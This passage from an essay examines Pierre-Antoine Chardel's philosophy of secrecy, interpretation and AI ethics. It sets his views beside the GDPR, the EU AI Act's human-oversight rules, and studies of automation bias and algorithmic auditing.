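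Supporters of tracing also had a serious argument. Lazega (2020), a critic, quotes their claim that refusing this "small contribution to collective life" would expose everyone to far heavier losses of liberty. Lockdown confined people regardless of how much they had revealed about themselves, so an app that shortened it might have increased freedom overall. StopCovid did not work well enough for this argument to justify it, but the argument could justify a better app. Health officials have long asked patients with dangerous infections whom they met, and a right to secrecy that stopped officials from asking would be hard to defend in an epidemic.

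### Berns on discretion, Borradori on leaks

Berns, Rouvroy's co-author, gave an interview for the same issue of *Rue Descartes* and returned to the subject in *Les secrets de la transparence*, an article on search engines. Berns argues that transparency requires some discretion. A search engine makes the web visible by ranking pages, but Google keeps most of its ranking method secret. One justification is that authors who knew the method would write for the ranking instead of for readers, which would spoil the results. A good interface is also like a window, because people see through it and forget it is there.

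Berns is describing hidden rules here, not defending private life. He thinks this discretion weakens subjectivation, as profiling does. He contrasts transparency with *publicité*, the older principle that certain acts, such as the passing of a law, must be public. That principle leaves room for secrecy and private life, whereas the demand for transparency extends to real persons and has no natural limit.

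In *Le reste de la transparence*, Berns and Frémineur (2018) distinguish publicity, which is meant to limit domination, from transparency, which relies on the people being observed to behave well. They cite Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, who suggested that people should perhaps not do things they want to keep secret. Under that advice, a man who wanted to keep his religious doubts private would stop reading about religion.

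The philosopher Giovanna Borradori defends a right to secrecy against the hope that leaking what institutions hide will serve democracy. Leaks can expose private people along with officials, so her concern is close to Chardel's. But Chardel cannot reject leaks altogether, because he, Harvey and Volat doubt that the silence about American surveillance would have ended without Snowden. A defender of secrecy can accept Snowden's leak and still oppose the release of everything, because Snowden gave his documents to journalists, who chose what to print.

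### Who should be transparent?

Democracies need transparency to hold power to account. Secrecy also protects ministers who take bribes, companies that hide defects and men who beat their wives at home, and anyone who defends a right to secrecy has to explain why these people can't claim it. In the passage that Labrecque and Lemieux quote, Derrida goes on to say that there are also abuses of secrecy.

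The best reply separates the transparency of persons from the transparency of systems, which means that auditors or the people affected by an institution or algorithm can inspect it. Someone can consistently oppose the first and demand the second. The black boxes fail on both counts because they expose the connections of people whom nobody suspects and the public cannot examine the algorithm.

Chardel doesn't draw this distinction in his I'MTech interview, where "transparency" refers only to the exposure of people's activities. *The French Intelligence Act*, which he co-wrote, condemns both the surveillance of citizens and the lack of control over the state, but it doesn't identify two kinds of transparency. So the distinction is a reply made on his behalf, although it fits what he wrote about the Act. Berns comes closer to it with his idea of publicity, suggesting that technical rules should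 become visible and open to disobedience, as laws are.

The distinction does not settle every case, because people run institutions. A minister's shareholdings are personal information, but voters need to know about them if the minister regulates those companies. Berns's idea of publicity applies to specified acts, so it would allow a law to require the minister to declare interests but not to disclose medical records. *Numérique et droit* (2020) similarly proposes that transparency should be proportionate to its purpose and respect the secrecy that public and private interests require.

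Domestic violence is a harder case. A man who beats his wife holds no office and runs no system, yet secrecy gives him power over her. She may need secrecy too, to hide her new address from him. A general right to secrecy doesn't settle whose secrecy to protect. A court has to look at what each is hiding and from whom, so it must sometimes force a private person to disclose information.

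## What place does Chardel give to opacity and human judgment in AI ethics and regulation?

Chardel gives the interpretation of human acts a central place in *L'empire du signal*, his 2020 book on the shift from writing to screens, and this is the best starting point for understanding his views on AI. A court that weighs one person's secret against another's, for example, has to decide what their acts meant, and it can't do so from a record of the acts alone.

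### Signals and signs

The book's main contrast is between signals, which people react to, and signs, which they have to interpret. A phone's buzz is a signal, and its owner responds by picking it up. If a letter from an estranged brother ends "Yours sincerely", that is a sign, because he may be cold, joking or unsure how to finish, and only someone who knows the family can guess which.

According to the reviewer for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Chardel associates the signal with the short term, which favours codes and quick responses, and the sign with the slower time of reflection. He applies this to workplaces that send more and more messages in the belief that constant contact gets more done. Staff who must always be reachable lose the pauses they could use to think or write, and eventually people stop listening to one another.

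Chardel draws his remedy for the spread of automation from theories of writing. A written text leaves things unsaid, and its author isn't there to explain them, so readers must work out some of the meaning themselves. Chardel calls a text a "play of presence and absence" and holds that the distance between author and reader makes interpretation possible. Screens tend to hide that distance, since an image can make viewers believe in whatever it shows. He thinks people have begun to hand reading and writing over to machines, and he speaks of a "failure of interpretation". He offers the art of reading signs as an "antidote" that helps people develop an "intelligence of contexts".

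Chardel holds that interpretation is never final, and historians are one of his models. He prefers the phrase "work of memory" to "duty of memory" because a duty to remember can cut short the critical work of asking what happened. A town can fulfil that duty by hearing the same speech at its war memorial every year, but a historian who learns that the army itself shot two of the men named there has to ask again what happened.

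This is an incomplete remedy for automation because it is aimed at the people who look at screens. Better reading might help a claimant understand the letter that stops her payments without getting them restarted. For the argument to address automated decisions, it must also apply to the officials who make them.

### From interpretation to opacity

Chardel supplies a premise for that wider argument when he writes that understanding human affairs differs from explaining them, and that no attempt at modelling can replace understanding.

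Suppose a school's software alerts the head teacher when a pupil, Karim, misses three mornings in a fortnight. The record shows that he was absent, but not why. He may have been taking his little sister to her own school, avoiding a bully or sleeping late. The head could collect more data, and Karim's phone data might show he was outside his sister's school at half past eight. That would narrow the possibilities, but he could also have gone there to meet a friend. Each new record needs interpreting too, and Karim himself may explain his absences differently a year later. If people are like this, no data set can settle who they are. A decision that depends on what an act meant, such as whether to punish Karim or help him, therefore needs someone who can weigh the context.

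The conclusion doesn't apply to the many decisions that don't depend on what anyone meant. An office that pays a pension from the age of 67 needs a date of birth, and a caseworker who "interpreted" it would only create room for favouritism. The argument also doesn't establish by itself that Karim has a right to keep his reasons to himself, because the limits of data might equally justify questioning him for hours. To rule out such questioning, Chardel needs the respect for other people's secrecy on which he bases the right to secrecy.

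This position can be called "interpretive opacity", though the name is not Chardel's. It holds that data cannot settle some things about a person, so others have to interpret them and the person may keep them secret. In the preface to the book by Khatchatourov and colleagues, Reber concludes from Chardel's account of an identity full of gaps that "a certain right to opacity" matters. The phrase is Reber's, and Chardel's own term, in the title of his 2020 article for *Rue Descartes*, is a right to secrecy.

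The phrase "right to opacity" is best known from Édouard Glissant, a writer from Martinique who claimed it for people whom colonial powers had tried to make understandable on European terms. Chardel gave a talk in 2021 on whether to "creolise" corporate social responsibility, and creolisation is another of Glissant's themes. This overlap suggests that Chardel knows Glissant's work, but not that his defence of secrecy comes from it.

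In debates about AI, "opacity" usually refers to software whose workings nobody can follow, and Chardel objects to opacity of this kind. In his chapter for Khatchatourov and colleagues, he wants people to decipher "information machines" and the systems of norms that organise them, partly by studying the history of the devices.

### What he has written about AI

AI is a recurring topic for Chardel, but he has not written a major book on it. In the same chapter, he objects to words that dull people's attention, including "intelligent", which companies now apply to homes, cars and cities. He accepts that using data to manage a city's traffic may bring real ecological benefits, but he complains that anyone who asks what life in such a city would be like soon comes across as a reactionary.

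TIB lists a 2018 report on ethics and autonomous agents, *Éthique et agents autonomes*. It shares its title with the French research project ETHICAA, in which computer scientists and philosophers studied how software agents might handle ethical conflicts. An engineer who builds such an agent has to turn ethical considerations into something a program can process. In his later book *L'empire du signal*, Chardel instead defends what resists modelling.

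*ChatGPT, Socrate et moi* (Avenati, Chardel et al., 2023), a three-page piece for *Esprit*, pairs ChatGPT with Socrates, who taught by asking questions. Chardel is one of five authors, so the piece is weak evidence for his individual views. The pairing still raises a difficulty for him. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words only repeat themselves when someone questions them, but a chatbot can answer. It can also take in Karim's explanation, compare it with his record and ask what happened on the third morning. The contrast between signal and sign fits an attendance alert much better than it fits a chatbot.

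Chardel could reply that the chatbot's answer is one more text for someone to interpret, and that someone must still be accountable to Karim for the decision. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Human judgment would then matter because people can bear responsibility, even if machines became good at handling context.

Three of Chardel's talks from 2024 are directly about AI. One is about what ethics can do as AI surges into people's lives, another is about ethics and society, and the third is about research and teaching. The title of the third mentions "hermeneutic" challenges alongside ethical and social ones. The worry about delegated reading applies naturally to teaching. A student who asks a chatbot to summarise a novel gets the plot without having to decide what the narrator was hiding, and a teacher may receive an essay that shows little of what the student understood. In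 2025 Chardel returned to an older interest with an article on what aesthetics can contribute to digital ethics.

### Public services

Chardel's 2023 article for *Éthique publique* is about online public services, and his chapter on identity helps explain why he would see an ethical question in them. There he warns that a single identifier for simplifying administrative procedures is "far from being insignificant from an existential point of view". He also quotes the philosopher Mark Hunyadi's observation that people must constantly respond to machines and follow their instructions, a way of life that nobody planned or chose.

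For example, a woman who has separated from her husband but still shares a flat with him must tick "single" or "couple" on an online benefits form before she can continue. At a counter, she could have explained her situation to someone. In Ouishare, Chardel says that systems which speak in people's place "infantilise" them, using the word in its original sense, from the Latin *infans*, someone who cannot speak.

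Some clerks at the counter were rude or prejudiced, whereas a form works the same way for shy and confident people. People who work during office hours may also prefer a website. Chardel's concern supports keeping a way to reach an official who can listen, which is a more modest demand than a return to paper.

### What Chardel asks for

Chardel is most specific about education. Schools teach pupils to comment on literary texts, and he wants pupils to apply the same skill to images, data flows and stories about technology, such as the series *Black Mirror*. He supports the media education promoted by Feenberg and by the internet anthropologist Éric Guichard, one of his co-authors on the ChatGPT piece. In the title of a 2017 text, he called the ethics of new technologies a major teaching challenge in the training of managers and engineers. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that people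 who can analyse a poem become better at questioning a risk score, which also requires some knowledge of statistics.

Chardel wants engineers and designers to collaborate with artists, who can make hidden data visible and show young engineers that technology is something to play with as well as use. He adds that visualisation is never enough by itself, because its value depends on what viewers do with it. He also says individuals need periods of chosen solitude and disconnection in which to think.

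Chardel is much more general about institutions. He repeats that what is technologically possible is not always humanly or socially desirable, but he doesn't say who should decide, at what stage, or with what power to stop a project. For example, a head teacher could agree with everything in *L'empire du signal* and still not know whether to switch off the attendance alerts.

The closest thing to a position on law is the 2019 article in The Conversation, which TIB lists among Chardel's works, although it draws on arguments that Khatchatourov developed. It calls the protections of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "clearly necessary", but argues that data protection policy usually treats people as already formed, with principles of their own and needing only the rights to act on them, when digital technology helps to shape what they become. The article expresses hope for "a more responsible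 form of data governance" but proposes no rule.

### How European law compares

European law already gives some protection to people whose situation needs interpreting. Chardel did not propose the following rules, but they are a concrete point of comparison for his general position.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The right to express a point of view is close to Chardel's concern, because it lets people add what the record leaves out.

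The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation might escape it by having an employee click "approve" under each score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned social scoring, among other practices. In social scoring, an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics over time and then treats them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. This ban fits Chardel's emphasis on context, since an unpaid library fine means something different when it counts against someone seeking a flat. The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Police may still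 use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for national security. It therefore offers little help against the black boxes of the French Intelligence Act, the automated surveillance that Chardel criticised in most detail.

The Act's transparency duties, most of which took effect on 2 August 2026, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and, in many cases, to mark artificial images, sound and text. Chardel's remark about visualisation applies here too. Viewers can learn from an "AI-generated" label where a picture came from, but they still have to work out why someone made it and what it leaves out.

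Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, meaning a person's power to understand, question and override a system's output. Cassar (2025), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, traces the Act's requirements to seven principles that a European Commission expert group set out, including human agency and oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help authorities decide who receives benefits. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

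Even then, Article 14 will require less than Chardel's argument does. It requires someone who can interpret the output, whereas Chardel is concerned with interpreting the person. The head teacher could know exactly how often the attendance alerts are wrong without ever speaking to Karim.

### Do human reviewers help?

Experiments give reason to doubt that a human reviewer will catch a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46% of the time.

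People do not always defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. They found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, however, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

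These results are a serious problem for anyone who thinks having a human involved is enough. Reading a mammogram takes skilled interpretation, yet a suggested answer still misled the readers. In the Dutch study, a reviewer's own prejudices could pass for sensitivity to context. Chardel's contrast may help explain the failures, because a caseworker who must clear two hundred flags a day has little choice but to treat each score as a signal. An office could ask caseworkers to hear the claimant and write down their own view before they see the score. This would take time and would not remove prejudice, so the claimant would also need a way to appeal.

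If interpretation never ends, as Chardel thinks, an official facing a deadline can never be sure of having understood the case. Institutions handle this by deciding on the evidence available and allowing someone to reopen the case later, which is another reason appeals matter.

### Auditing a system nobody can read

Outside auditors can also check what a model does to people without being able to explain how it reaches each result. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They compared its risk scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system had spent less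 on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A doctor reviewing one patient at a time could not easily have found this harm, because it lay in a pattern across thousands of people and each score may have looked reasonable by itself. Interpreting individual cases, as Chardel stresses, would have missed it too, which is a good reason not to rely on human judgment alone.

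Audits have the opposite limitation. An auditor could establish that the school's alerts flag poorer pupils too often, but not why Karim stayed away. Such an audit also needs sensitive records. Obermeyer and colleagues had to know patients' race and illnesses, so making the system transparent meant exposing those patients to some extent. Transparency and secrecy therefore conflict, but a defender of secrecy can accept an audit if the auditors keep the records strictly confidential and do not use what they learn against anyone.

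### Situated ethics

In *L'éthique située de l'IA et ses controverses* (2022), Rouvroy and the information scientist Manuel Zacklad argued for a situated ethics, which examines AI in the particular settings where people use it. They contrast it with "ethics-washing", in which organisations advertise ethical principles to look responsible without changing much.

Chardel agrees with critics of ethics-washing about settings, which are the starting point of his socio-philosophy. His criticism of words such as "intelligent" resembles their complaint, but he objects to language that makes a technology attractive, while they object to ethical language that makes an organisation look trustworthy. His own appeals to vigilance and creativity could also help a company look trustworthy, since it can host an artist and hold a seminar on interpretation without changing its products.

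Binding procedures may not solve this either. In a chapter on automated public administration, Tréguer places today's safeguards in the long history of computers in government and finds that officials manage each controversy in much the same way. He warns that the focus on procedure may fail to prevent the dangers and also avoids many of the democratic questions that the spread of these technologies raises. For example, a school could give every pupil notice of the attendance software, a human reviewer and a right of appeal without ever asking parents and teachers whether they want the software.
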